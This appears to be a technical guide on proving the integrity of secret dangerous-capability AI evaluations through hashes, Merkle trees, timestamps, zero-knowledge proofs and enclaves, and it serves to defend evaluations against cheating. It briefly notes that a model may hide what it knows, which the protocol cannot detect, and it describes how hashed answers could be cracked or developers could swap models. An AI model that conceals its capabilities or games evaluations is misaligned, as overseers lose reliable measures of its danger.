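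A salt does not protect copies of the questions that exist elsewhere. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studied small language models on hard science problems from a benchmark. The researchers had promised not to publish the benchmark's questions, and they stored only a hash of each prompt. Before releasing their data, they searched it for short word sequences from the questions and found 5,669 matches in 198 files. The models had restated the questions while reasoning about them, and the researchers had saved the reasoning. The search found 20,376 matches in the full set of raw files. The researchers decided to publish only the derived results and to put the raw data under the same access terms as the benchmark. Anyone who keeps transcripts from a dangerous-capability test should assume that the transcripts contain the test questions.

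### Building a Merkle tree

If an author commits to a test set with C = H(salt || manifest) and the manifest lists a single file containing all the items, she must later reveal the whole file or nothing. A Merkle tree lets her reveal one item and keep the rest hidden.

Here is the tree for four items. The 0 and 1 are single bytes that mark the kind of input.

```
L1 = H(0 || salt1 || item1)
L2 = H(0 || salt2 || item2)
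L3 = H(0 || salt3 || item3)
L4 = H(0 || salt4 || item4)

P = H(1 || L1 || L2)
Q = H(1 || L3 || L4)

root = H(1 || P || Q)
```

L1 to L4 are the *leaves*, and P, Q and the root are *inner nodes*. The manifest lists the root instead of the digest of the items file, so C covers every item through the root.

To open item 3, the author first opens the manifest, so that the checker knows the root. She then hands over item 3, its salt and two digests, L4 and P. The checker computes L3 from the item and its salt, combines it with L4 to get Q, and combines P with Q to get a root. If it matches the root in the manifest, item 3 was in the committed set, in third position. The checker doesn't learn the items that L4 and P were computed from.

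Larger trees work the same way. With 1,024 items, the author pairs 1,024 leaves into 512 nodes, those into 256, and so on, reaching the root after ten rounds. This requires 2,047 hash computations, which take a fraction of a second. An opening needs one sibling digest from each round, or 10 digests of 32 bytes each, for a total of 320 bytes. If the manifest listed every item's digest instead, a checker would need the other 1,023 digests, or 32,736 bytes. Doubling the number of items adds only one digest to an opening, so a set of about a million items needs 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

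Our test of 200 items doesn't fill a tree evenly. The author can add 56 leaves marked as empty, which makes 256 leaves and eight digests per opening. The manifest has to state the number of real items, because otherwise the author could hide spare questions in the extra leaves and open them when it suits her.

The tree is as binding as its hash function is collision-resistant. If an author could open position 3 to two different items under the same root, a checker could compare the two openings from the root downwards. The root is the same in both but the items differ, so at some level two different inputs must have produced the same digest, which is a collision in the hash function.

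#### A salt for every leaf

Opening item 3 exposes L4, the leaf of item 4. If L4 had no salt, anyone who guessed the wording of item 4 could confirm the guess by hashing it. If the text of a four-option question had leaked, hashing it with each of the four options marked correct would reveal the keyed answer.

Each leaf needs its own salt, because the author would have to reveal a shared salt with the first item she opened, and it would no longer protect the unopened items. The 1,024 salts take up only 32 kilobytes, but an author who would rather guard one secret can derive them all from a master key by feeding the key and each item's number into a keyed hash such as HMAC. Revealing one derived salt doesn't reveal the master key or the other salts.

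Separate salts also let an auditor spot-check a random sample of items.

#### Different hashes for leaves and inner nodes

Without the marker bytes, an author could present an inner node as an item. P would be the hash of 64 bytes, L1 followed by L2. The author could claim that L1 is a salt and L2 is a 32-byte item, and hashing them would give P. The author could therefore open the same root as a set of four items or three.

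The false item would be a string of random-looking bytes. An auditor would notice it in a written exam, but a test of hacking skills might include encrypted files or fragments of machine code, which also look random. With the markers, every leaf's input starts with 0 and every inner node's input starts with 1, so no input can be both.

Cryptographers call this *domain separation*. NIST notes that the SHA-3 standard supports it directly, so functions with different names give unrelated outputs even though they share the same core.

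### Publishing the questions with hashed answers

In the scheme described so far, only someone with access to the sealed files can score a model. Paul Bricman's *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes publishing the questions in plain text with a hash of each answer, so that anyone can run the test. Websites check passwords in a similar way, by storing a hash of the password, hashing what the visitor types and comparing the two.

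Several experts and an auditor build the test together:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes every answer with its question as the salt, and sends the auditor the questions with the hashed answers.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions without the hashes. The experts answer the ones they are confident about, hash their answers in the same way and return them.
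3. The auditor drops every question with too few answers, and every question on which the hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashed answers.

The auditor can check whether the experts agree without reading their answers. A developer then asks a model the questions, hashes its answers and counts the matches.

Answers have to match character for character. If one expert writes "aspirin" and another writes "acetylsalicylic acid", the hashes differ and the auditor discards a good question. Bricman therefore recommends questions with one standard answer, such as a chemical's name or its SMILES string, which represents the molecule as a line of text. This excludes most questions about planning, troubleshooting or judgement.

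The answers must also be hard to guess, because the salt is public. Using the question as the salt stops an attacker from hashing a list of likely answers once and checking the results against every question, but she can still try the list on one question at a time. The salt can't be kept secret here, since anyone who can check a model's answer can also check a guess.

As a remedy, Bricman suggests slowing each check with argon2id, a password-hashing function designed to use a lot of memory and computing time. With 128 repetitions and 100 mebibytes of memory, it computes about one hash a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. At that rate, scoring one attempt at 200 questions would take 200 minutes, and trying a list of 100,000 chemical names on a single question would take 69 days. An attacker who rents 1,000 cores, however, could try the same list in 100 minutes. Bricman claims only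 that slow hashing makes the answers harder to find. He wants the attack to be hard enough that people turn to other ways of getting the knowledge.

A language model can greatly reduce the computation the attack needs. Its first guess may rarely be right, but its first hundred may often include the answer, and a hundred guesses take 100 minutes on one core. The attacker can then use the hash to identify the correct guess, which the model could not do reliably. Bricman replies that a model with the answer among its best guesses already had some of the knowledge. That is fair, but confirmation is still very useful to someone who would otherwise have to test each guess in a laboratory. The problem also grows as models improve, because a better model needs fewer guesses.

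Bricman shows that revealing only the number of correct answers would not fix the problem. An attacker could change one answer, resubmit the whole set and see whether the total goes up or down, then repeat this for each question.

He also examined ways the score could mislead. A model may hide what it knows, and the protocol cannot detect this. A developer may lie about the score in either direction, so the method suits developers who want to know the truth about their own models. Bricman hoped that zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the evidence for it, might one day confirm that a given model had earned a given score. He was less worried that someone would train a model on the test, because each answer is only right or wrong and every check is slow, so the training would get little feedback.

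### When the questions are dangerous

The main objection to *Hashmarks* is that some questions are dangerous even without their answers, because they reveal which steps in a harmful procedure matter. Two hundred such questions from several experts would amount to a research plan.

Bricman recognises part of this problem. He warns that a published test could draw attention to dangerous subjects, and cites an account of how al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly said they were easy to produce. Conspicuously hiding the answers might attract even more people, including some who just want to show that they can crack the hashes.

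Bricman suggests hiding the sensitive questions among many harmless ones. But if only 20 of 200 questions matter, a model could score 90% and miss all 20, or score 10% by answering only those 20 correctly. He considers both cases extremely unlikely but possible. The test's author could keep a sealed list of the important questions and score them separately, but then outsiders could no longer calculate the score that matters. Adding harmless questions also doesn't help when a question is too dangerous to publish.

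Bricman also considers disguising the questions. One idea is to transform a question so that people cannot read it but a model's response stays the same, though a model might then be able to translate it back. Another is to release the test in stages, with the answers to each batch serving as the key to the next. Only someone who knew the earlier answers could read the later questions, but everyone's attention would turn to the first batch, which would still be in plain text.

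The method suits tests whose answers are hazardous but whose questions are not. If the questions are hazardous too, they have to stay secret, with only a salted commitment to them published, and someone has to run the model on them without publishing either the model or the questions.

### Other ways to hide answers

Two papers at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, also publish the questions but protect the answers differently.

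*CapBencher* is mainly a defence against contamination. It prepares several correct answers to each question and publishes only one of them, chosen at random. A model that hasn't seen the published answers can only guess which one was chosen, which limits the score it can expect. On a 200-question test with two equally likely answers per question, even a perfect model would average 100. A score of 124 would occur by luck less than once in a thousand runs and would suggest that the model had seen the published answers. *CapBencher* reports that the altered test still ranks models in the same order.

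That makes it a useful alarm for ordinary benchmarks, but it wouldn't make a hazardous benchmark safe, because the published answer is still correct and an attacker needs only one correct answer.

In *P⁴Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues keep the answers private altogether. A model's developer submits a zero-knowledge proof that an answer is correct, which anyone can check without learning the answer. The researchers tried this on two kinds of mathematical problem. In one, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. The other is the discrete logarithm problem. A tiny example is to find a power of 5 that leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. The answer is the sixth power, 15,625, and a proof would show that the developer has such an exponent without revealing the 6. Zhao and colleagues report that the method distinguished between leading models and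 that producing and checking the proofs was practical.

A short program can check the answers to both kinds of problem. It usually can't check the answer to a question about a laboratory procedure, which may require an expert's opinion or an experiment. The proof also shows only that the developer has a correct answer, so proving that a particular model produced it requires additional methods.

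## Proving the date

When the test author publishes her commitment C with the date 3 March beside it, the date is only her claim. She could finish the file in April, set her computer's clock back and save it with a March date. Git also lets users choose the date of each saved version. The digest doesn't prove the date either, since a file has the same digest whenever she computes it.

Some researchers acknowledge this limit in their own records. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) prints the hashes and file times of 16 experiment plans, but presents the list "as a record, not as proof" because no outsider attested to the times. For *LuthorSQL* (2026), a study of a model that writes database queries, the researchers hashed every plan when they wrote it, but they did not save one of the plans to their repository until they saved the results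 it was meant to precede. They intend to use an external registry in future. Anthropic's ledger of commitments, described in a later section, also relies on dates that the company recorded itself.

An outside timestamp should come from someone who gains nothing from a false date. A study registry is the simplest source. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of anomaly detection, registered hashes of its files with OSF, a public research registry, four times between 13 and 16 October 2026. OSF recorded each time to the minute and kept the entries closed until the paper appeared. For work done after the last registration, private records are the only evidence of the date.

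A reader of those entries has to trust the registry. Other methods give more precise times, or don't depend on a single organisation.

### A signed token from a timestamp authority

A timestamp authority is a service that signs digests together with the current time. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out the standard procedure, usually called RFC 3161:

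1. The author sends the authority C, the name of the hash function and a large random number called a nonce.
2. The authority checks that C has the right length for that hash function. It must not examine C in any other way.
3. The authority puts C, the time, the nonce, a serial number and an identifier for its own rules into a token, and signs the token with a key that it uses only for timestamps.
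4. The author checks the signature, confirms that the token contains her C and her nonce, and looks up whether the authority has revoked its certificate. The nonce shows that nobody has sent her an old reply again.

Anyone can later check the token without contacting the authority, using the certificate that links the signing key to the authority. The token doesn't include the name of the person who requested it, so an author who wants to be tied to C must also publish C under her own name.

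A timestamp token states the time to at least the second and can include a margin of error. If it gives 14:00:00 with an accuracy of two seconds, the authority created it between 13:59:58 and 14:00:02. If a second authority has an accuracy of three seconds, a checker can order the two tokens only if their stated times are more than five seconds apart.

A timestamp token's reliability depends on the authority's honesty, its clock and its signing key. A dishonest authority can put any time it likes on a token, and so can a thief who copies the key. After a theft, nobody can trust any token signed with that key, including the old ones. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, which may help to separate genuine tokens from forged ones, or that the author get a second token from a different authority.

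If a timestamp authority revokes its certificate and gives a harmless reason, such as closing down, its earlier tokens stay valid. If it leaves the reason blank, the standard treats all of them as invalid, even if the authority retired in an orderly way.

### Linked timestamps

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta of the research company Bellcore proposed procedures that make it infeasible to backdate or postdate a document, even with the help of the timestamping service. One method is to link each timestamp to the one before it.

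The textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* gives a version in which the service numbers its requests. For request n, it returns the following, with longer names here in place of the book's symbols:

```
stamp[n] = Sign(n, name[n], digest[n], time[n],
                name[n-1], digest[n-1], stamp[n-1], link[n])

link[n]  = H(name[n-1], digest[n-1], stamp[n-1], link[n-1])
```

Each link contains the previous link, so it depends on every earlier request. After the next request arrives, the service also tells the author who sent it. If someone later disputes her date, she can ask the customers just before and after her in the chain for their stamps. To insert a new request into last month's records, the service would have to change every later link, and those links would no longer match the stamps other customers hold.

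A service could still invent a whole chain with imaginary customers. To prevent this, the service regularly prints its latest link in a newspaper. Surety, a company that began selling linked timestamps in 1995, used the *New York Times*.

Suppose a service prints a link in a newspaper every Sunday and the author submits C on Tuesday 3 March 2026. Her stamp falls between the links printed on 1 March and 8 March, so a checker who distrusts the service entirely can still place it in that week. This is enough to show that C existed before a test on 10 March. For a test on 5 March, the checker would have to rely on the service's own clock or on the neighbouring customers.

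A busy service can gather the requests from each short period into a Merkle tree and link only the roots. It then doesn't record the order of requests within the same period.

The newspaper evidence does not depend on a signing key that could be stolen. In a later talk, *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta said the scheme's security depends on two things: one-way hash functions and reliable access to certain hash values. If no library kept the newspaper and the service has lost its records, the author may be unable to prove the date.

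### Anchoring in Bitcoin

Bitcoin's public ledger can take the newspaper's place. It consists of blocks of transactions, and each block contains the hash of the one before it. Adding a block takes an enormous amount of computation, so anyone rewriting an old block would have to redo the computation for that block and all later ones while the rest of the network kept adding more.

OpenTimestamps, a free open-source system, puts many users' digests into one Bitcoin transaction:

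1. The author's software combines the file's digest with a random value, hashes the result and sends it to several public servers called calendars.
2. Each calendar collects the digests it receives into a Merkle tree and puts the root in a Bitcoin transaction.
3. A Bitcoin miner includes the transaction in a block.
4. The author's software fetches the missing hashes and saves a complete proof, which leads step by step from her file to the block.

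To check the proof, an auditor repeats the hashes and compares the result with her own copy of Bitcoin's blocks. She doesn't have to trust the calendars or the author. A website can run the check for her, but then she has to trust the website.

A blockchain timestamp is less precise than a timestamp token. A new block appears about every ten minutes, but a digest may wait longer for its transaction. Miners set the block times, and the network accepts some inaccuracy, including times up to two hours ahead. An auditor should therefore allow a margin of a few hours.

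The proof is incomplete until step 4. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, was published while the timestamp for its prediction files was still awaiting a Bitcoin block. According to the paper, the time depends on the calendars until then. If a calendar never completes the timestamp, the author can resubmit the digest but will get a later date. This is why the software uses several calendars.

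The delay affected *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026). Gracia looked for outdated legal texts and other corrected errors in training data, and asked five models about passages that the EU had since corrected. He hashed the plan and programs for each step and timestamped them through OpenTimestamps. Gracia reports that for three steps, the Bitcoin block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so only his own logs show that those plans came first.

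### Public logs and witnesses

A test author can also enter C in an append-only log, a public list whose operator can add entries but can't remove any without being caught. Certificate Transparency, which helps browser makers detect wrongly issued website certificates, uses such logs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* recommends keeping an AI grader's records in the same kind of log, each with an RFC 3161 timestamp. The grant agency would also enter its approved model, rubric and prompt, so that it couldn't secretly change them later.

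The log is a Merkle tree that grows. The operator regularly signs its root, its size and the time. When a log grows from four entries to six, the roots are related like this:

```
R        = H(1 || L5 || L6)
old root = root of entries 1 to 4
new root = H(1 || old root || R)
```

The operator publishes R, and anyone who kept the old root can compute the new one and compare. If the operator had altered or deleted one of the first four entries, the comparison would fail. A short list of digests can also show that C is in the log, as it can for an item in a test set.

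The operator could still keep two logs, showing the auditor one that contains C and the public another that does not. Each log would pass the check. Independent organisations called witnesses prevent this. Each witness remembers the last root it saw and signs a new one only after checking that it extends the last. An auditor might accept a root only if at least three of five known witnesses have signed it. Any two groups of three out of five overlap, so to show two versions the operator would need at least one witness to sign both.

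Witnesses can add the time from their own clocks, which gives several independent dates precise to seconds or minutes. Without these times, only the log operator vouches for the date, although the order of entries is still fixed. The method fails if enough witnesses cooperate with the operator or have the same owner. The author should also save the proof for her entry, since the operator may close the log.

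### The latest date and the earliest date

All of these methods give only the latest date for C.

To set an earliest date for the manifest, the author can include a public value that nobody could have predicted. NIST runs a randomness beacon that publishes a signed random value every minute. If the manifest contains the value from noon on 3 March, the author must have completed it after noon that day. This assumes that nobody at NIST passed the value on early, since the beacon's operator could know it in advance.

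Old beacon values stay available, so an author could put a value from March into a manifest in June. The value therefore doesn't prevent backdating and can't replace the timestamp. With both, the checker knows that the author completed the package between the beacon value's release and the timestamp.

Neither bound shows when the author wrote the questions. An author can take questions written in 2023, add today's beacon value and timestamp the result today. The questions may contain better evidence. If one depends on a finding that nobody knew before February, the author wrote it in February or later.

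Proof of an earliest date is more useful for things that must happen after the commitment. If an auditor signs a statement that includes a fresh beacon value, she must have signed it after the value appeared. The release of a new model can also set an earliest date, as in the protocol of Thomas and colleagues, because researchers without early access can't get results from the model before its release. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* has no such evidence for its prediction files. It takes the timestamp to show that the predictions were fixed before the analysis, but the timestamp shows only that they existed by that date, and someone could have analysed them before then.

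### A worked timeline

Suppose in our example the author adds the noon beacon value to the manifest on 3 March, computes C and gets a token two hours later. All dates in the example are invented.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Training data cut-off | developer's statement |
| 3 March, 12:00 | Beacon value appears | NIST's signed record |
| 3 March, 14:00 | Timestamp on C | authority's signed token |
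| 6 March | Developer freezes the model | developer's records |
| 10 March | Test | developer's and testers' logs |
| 24 March | Report | public copies |

The auditor can be confident that the author completed the manifest between 12:00 and 14:00 on 3 March. If the test logs are accurate, the manifest also predates the answers of 10 March.

The model may have trained on the items even though C came almost seven weeks after the cut-off. The items may have been on the internet for years before the author put them in the file. The cut-off also usually refers to the main body of training data, and the developer may have tuned the model on other material until 6 March. If somebody leaked the items on 4 March, the developer had two days to use them.

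The timeline also doesn't rule out that the author tried the items on an earlier version of the model in February, dropped those it answered too well, and then made the commitment. Showing whether the frozen model was the one tested, and whether it answered these items, requires separate evidence, which is covered in the next section.

A token dated after the test wouldn't prove that the author cheated, since she may have forgotten to send C to the authority earlier.

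### An AI experiment with both bounds

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, combined timestamps with a beacon in an experiment on harmless material. He asked two OpenAI models to turn written psychological theories into small programs and compared two ways of presenting the same theory. A random draw assigned the presentations to slots, so a reader might suspect him of choosing a convenient draw or adjusting the analysis to fit it.

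He sealed the design, the analysis and the criteria for success, and had the seal timestamped by an RFC 3161 authority and three OpenTimestamps calendars. The seal named a beacon value that did not exist yet. On 7 August 2026 the authority's token gave 17:33:22 UTC, and NIST published the chosen value at 19:28:00, almost two hours later. The draw came from this formula:

draw = SHA-256(label || digest of the seal || beacon value)

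The first 16 bits determined the presentation in 16 pairs of slots. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and Panossian could not have known the result when he made the seal. He then hashed all 320 requests to the models as one set and had the hash timestamped before sending any of them. His software accepted a reply only if OpenAI recorded its creation time as later than the time in the timestamp token. A test author could similarly use a future beacon value to select the items an auditor will inspect.

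The hypothesis failed by a wide margin, so he had no favorable result for the precautions to protect. The precautions also meant that he had to repeat three of 640 runs in the second stage of the analysis, because the runs stopped when a routine check of the stored timestamps took longer than 30 seconds.

This was also Panossian's fourth attempt. He abandoned the first seal after a missing file stopped the program, and the second when his computer went to sleep 29 minutes before the beacon value appeared. In the third attempt the models answered all 320 requests, but he stopped before computing any results because the next step could not run. He published a timestamped record of each failure. Without those records, a reader could suspect that he had kept drawing until he liked the outcome. He acknowledges that the earlier attempts could still have influenced the final design.

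He also says his records can't rule out secret requests to the models, because OpenAI doesn't publicly sign its replies. A test author's timestamps can't rule out an unreported trial run either.

### Keeping the evidence for decades

A government may want to examine a dangerous-capability test many years after the author made the commitment. By then the timestamp authority's certificate will have expired, and the authority may no longer exist. In Panossian's case, the certificate for the beacon's signatures was valid only until 4 September 2026, four weeks after the draw.

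An old token is harder to check once its certificate has expired, though expiry doesn't make the token false. Someone may have stolen the retired key and used it to backdate a token. Adams and colleagues therefore advise users to have their tokens timestamped again. RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, describes two kinds of renewal.

In a *timestamp renewal*, the author hashes the old token and gets a new token for that hash. Suppose her 2026 token depends on a certificate that expires in 2036. A renewal in 2035 proves that the old token existed while its certificate was valid, so a key stolen in 2040 can't cast doubt on it. She can renew without opening the secret files, and can keep renewing for as long as necessary.

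A *hash-tree renewal* replaces a hash function that is becoming weak. The author hashes the original data again with a stronger function, adds the hash of the earlier timestamps and has the result timestamped. She needs the secret files to do this, since nobody can calculate the new digest from the old one. She also has to replace the digests listed inside the manifest. Every new hash still needs a salt, or the renewal would reveal what the first commitment hid.

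A SHA-256 collision attack discovered in 2040 would not immediately undo a commitment made in 2026. To match the old digest with a different file, the author would need a second-preimage attack, which is much harder. She should still renew the timestamp early, because once second-preimage attacks are practical, a new timestamp can no longer show which file was the original.

Linked timestamps and Bitcoin proofs have no certificates that expire, but they also need renewal if their hash function weakens. Renewal should leave the old evidence untouched. Panossian found that 71 of his 76 OpenTimestamps proofs had reached Bitcoin blocks and the other five were from the same day. He completed them only on copies, because changing the originals would have changed their hashes, which he had already sealed.

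### Choosing a combination

| Method | Whom the checker trusts | Time resolution | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own record | the author | none that is independent | she can write any date |
| RFC 3161 token | one authority | about a second | dishonest authority, wrong clock, stolen key |
| Linked timestamps | the newspaper's date; the service for anything finer | often a week | lost newspapers or missing links |
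| OpenTimestamps | the Bitcoin network | a few hours | incomplete or lost proof |
| Public log with witnesses | enough independent witnesses | seconds to minutes | witnesses collude, or the log closes |

For a secret test set, a sensible combination is RFC 3161 tokens from two unrelated authorities, an OpenTimestamps proof and an entry in a witnessed public log, all for the same commitment C. The tokens give a precise time within seconds. The OpenTimestamps proof, which is anchored in Bitcoin, remains useful if both authorities lose their keys, and the log lets outsiders find the commitment. A beacon value in the manifest is optional.

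The author should have the completed Bitcoin proof before anyone runs the first item. Leaving at least a day between the commitment and the test makes a margin of a few hours harmless, and would have avoided the problem with the three steps in Gracia's study. She should store the tokens, certificates, revocation lists and completed proofs with the files and the salt, and give the auditor a copy of everything that isn't secret. Someone also needs to be responsible for renewing the tokens before the first certificate expires.

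## Showing that the committed set was the one used

In September the auditor opens the commitment and finds that the manifest, the 200 items and the timestamp all match. She still has only the developer's word that the model answered those items on 10 March. The developer could have run an easier set, run the right set on a weaker model, or trained the model on the items beforehand, and the digest would match in every case. To rule these out, the developer also has to commit to the model, and the parties need evidence that ties both commitments to the run.

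### Two commitments before the test

As before, the test author commits to the test before she sees how the model behaves. The developer commits to the model before seeing the test, so it can't adjust the model to fit the items. Neither commitment reveals anything, so either can come first, as long as both are made before the model receives the first item.

| Mistake | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Author commits after seeing the answers | changing the items to raise or lower the score |
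| Developer commits after seeing the items | tuning the model to those items |
| Developer never commits | testing several models and reporting one, or releasing a different model from the one tested |

Companies have good reason to test several models, but doing so lets them choose which result to publish. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a leading AI company tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and then published the top scorer. On a dangerous-capability test, a developer would be tempted to publish the lowest scorer instead. A developer could commit to all 27 variants, so its agreement with the test author has to name one commitment as the model under test.

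The developer makes the model commitment in the same way as the author makes hers:

M = H(salt || model manifest)

The model manifest lists the digest of the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. It should also cover the software that runs the model, the standing instructions and any filter that blocks dangerous requests, because each can change the answers without changing the weights. Developers often round the weights to a shorter number format to make a model cheaper to run. This changes the digest, so the developer should commit to the version that will be tested.

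Outsiders can't recompute M, because developers guard their weights even more closely than test authors guard their questions. An auditor working on the developer's premises could hash both packages and watch the run. If the developer won't allow that, the parties need a cryptographic proof or special hardware.

### Why a test set wears out

An outside tester usually sends the questions through the developer's API, the online interface that customers use. Trask and colleagues point out that this gives the developer every question in plain text. The developer may promise not to log the questions, and may keep that promise, but a mistake could still put them into a later model's training data. After the run on 10 March, the author should treat all 200 items as known to the developer, even though they will still match the commitment C.

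Leaks of this kind seem to be common among ordinary benchmarks. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leakage in about half of 31 models, and Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that contamination inflates scores more when it is heavier and when the model is larger.

Contamination can raise or lower the score on a dangerous-capability test. A model that has memorised the answers looks more dangerous than it is, while one that has learned to refuse those particular questions looks safer, although it may still help with similar ones. The developer's staff may train in such refusals unintentionally if they collect dangerous-looking requests from the logs, without recognising that some are test items, and train the next model to refuse them.

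Suppose the developer's next model scores 35% on the same 200 items in the autumn and 62% on 200 new items written by the same experts. The gap of 54 items is far too large to be luck, so either the new items are easier or the old set is compromised. A hash check would not show which, because both sets would pass it.

The author can prepare for this by writing 1,000 items at the start, dividing them into five batches and committing to all of them with one Merkle tree. She uses each batch on only one model. The later batches keep the original date, so nobody can accuse her of writing them to suit a later model. They are fresh only if nobody has leaked them, so she should keep a record of everyone who has had a copy.

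### Items independent of the model

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model certified at over 99% accuracy on an audit set its provider already knew scored under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The certificate was genuine and the proof behind it was sound, but the certificate covered only the questions the provider had seen. The same problem therefore applies to language models, though the size of the gap may not, because the main experiments used small models and tables of data such as credit records.

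Luck and colleagues reviewed nine earlier schemes for certifying private models and judged six at least partly vulnerable. They write that the main thing to check for most schemes is whether the provider must commit before seeing the audit data. Several papers didn't state when the provider commits, or suggested using public data.

Their remedy is to require test data that is independent of both the model and its training data. They call the procedure *commit-sample-prove*:

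1. The provider commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws n random items from the whole population of possible questions and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves, without revealing the model, that the committed model's error rate on those items is low enough.

The model is fixed in step 2, so the provider can no longer adapt it to the items. The result on the sample then supports a claim about the whole population, within a margin of error that depends on n.

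Let t be the highest error rate the auditor wants to accept, and δ a margin for chance variation in the sample. The auditor passes the model if its error rate on the sample is at most t + δ. A model whose true error rate is t or lower will almost always pass, and one whose true rate is above t + 2δ will almost always fail. With a sample of n items, the chance of a mistake in either case is at most 2e^(−2nδ²). For 10,000 items and a margin of two percentage points, this bound is about 0.07%. Keeping the same bound with a margin of one point takes 40,000 items.

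Few dangerous-capability tests have nearly that many items. With 200 items and a 5% chance of error, the same formula gives a margin of 9.6 points, so a score of 62% is consistent with a true success rate from about 52% to 72%. The formula is cautious, and a calculation designed for right-or-wrong answers narrows the range to about 55% to 69%. Both ranges include the 60% threshold, so even a fresh, honestly run test of this size can't show whether the model's true success rate is above or below it.

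The formula also assumes that the auditor draws the items at random from a defined population, whereas experts usually write a dangerous-capability test question by question. The author can get closer to the assumption with a large pool. This also solves a problem that commit-sample-prove leaves open, since its auditor picks the items after the developer has committed, and a suspicious developer may want proof that she didn't pick them to suit herself:

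1. The author commits to a pool of 2,000 items and names a future value of the NIST randomness beacon.
2. The developer publishes M before that value appears.
3. The beacon value selects 200 items by a published formula.
4. The model answers them.

Neither side can influence the selection from the pool. The result then applies to the pool as a whole, but someone still has to judge how well the pool represents the danger.

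The author can also break the independence by trying draft items on an earlier version of the model and choosing among them. Drawing at random from a pool built this way doesn't restore it, so the manifest should list the models she used while writing the items.

### Proving the run without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the model behind M produced the answers. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration on several kinds of model, using zkSNARKs, which are zero-knowledge proofs that are short and quick to check.

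Their software translates a model into a long list of arithmetic conditions, called constraints, that hold only if the model's calculations are correct. For each question x, the developer runs the model to get an answer y and produces a proof that they know weights with the digest H(W) and that running those weights on x gives y. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. If every proof in a test contains the same H(W), the same model gave all the answers.

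Producing the proofs was very expensive in 2024. South and colleagues measured the cost of proving a single calculation by each model:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 megabytes |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 gigabytes |
| nanoGPT (language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 219 gigabytes |

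The size of the proving key, a file the prover needs for every proof, was the main limit on how large a model could be. The language model took almost 20 times as long as the image generator, although it had a quarter of the parameters. The time depends on the number of constraints, and the language model had 9.4 million while the image generator had 2.0 million.

A language model also needs a separate proof for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. If our 200 items had one-letter answers, nanoGPT would need 200 proofs, which would take one machine 6.4 days at the 2024 speed. Answers of 200 tokens each would require 40,000 proofs and take about three and a half years. Many machines could share the work, but nanoGPT is tiny compared with any model that might be dangerous. South and colleagues concluded that the computation required ruled out frontier models at the time. Luck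 and colleagues still give the computation required for proofs as a reason to limit the number of audit items.

South and colleagues suggest "predict, then prove", in which the model answers at its normal speed and the proofs follow minutes or days later, so the developer can use the answers in the meantime. The same method can show whether the developer has released the model it tested. A customer who doubts an answer can ask the developer to prove that it came from weights with the same H(W). Each challenge covers only one answer, but if customers choose answers at random, a developer who often substitutes another model will probably be caught.

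For a hazardous test, the individual answers must also stay secret. The developer can make a further proof that checks all the other proofs and reveals only the score. This is fairly simple for multiple-choice questions, where marking means comparing two letters. It's much harder when marking means running a program the model wrote. If another language model marks the answers, the developer has to prove that model's calculations too.

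South and colleagues also considered private benchmarks. A company could publish a hash of the test set, keep the questions and answers secret, and prove that its new model scores higher than its old one on the same set. They acknowledge that readers can't interpret a score on an unknown test by itself, and need a comparison or a test set from someone they trust. With our commitments, the developer would prove that it knows a test package that opens C and a model that opens M, and that running the model on that package gives 124 correct answers.

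To make that proof, however, the developer needs both the weights and the questions, so a zero-knowledge proof can hide the test from the public but not from the developer. Commit-sample-prove has the same limitation, because the auditor sends the items to the provider. Each proof therefore uses up the items, which is a serious drawback when a set took experts months to write.

### Running the test in an enclave

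An enclave, a protected computing environment inside an ordinary data centre, can hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the test author. The processor encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory with a key that the machine's operator can't read.

Each party also needs to know what program is running before sending it anything secret. Trask and colleagues describe three steps:

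- Measurement: as each layer of software loads, the enclave hashes it. The processor signs the hashes with a key that depends on secrets built into the chip. The signed list is called an *attestation report*.
- Reproducible builds: anyone can rebuild the software from its public source code and get the same bytes, and so the same hashes. Without this, a hash shows that the program is fixed but not what it does.
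- Verification: each party compares the hashes in the report with the expected ones and checks the manufacturer's certificate. As with a timestamp token, a nonce from the party rules out an old report.

Schnabl (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed using enclaves to make AI safety benchmarks verifiable. To tie a run to commitments C and M, the program inside could work like this:

```
receive test package and its salt from the author
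receive model package and its salt from the developer

stop unless the test package opens C
stop unless the model package opens M

run the model on the items
grade the answers by the rules in the manifest
sign (C, M, score, number of items, nonce)
delete everything and shut down
```

The program can sign the result with a key it creates at the start and places in the attestation report. A reader who checks the report and the signature knows that this program checked that the packages matched C and M and produced this score from them. If the developer uploads a weaker model, or the author uploads 188 items instead of 200, the program stops.

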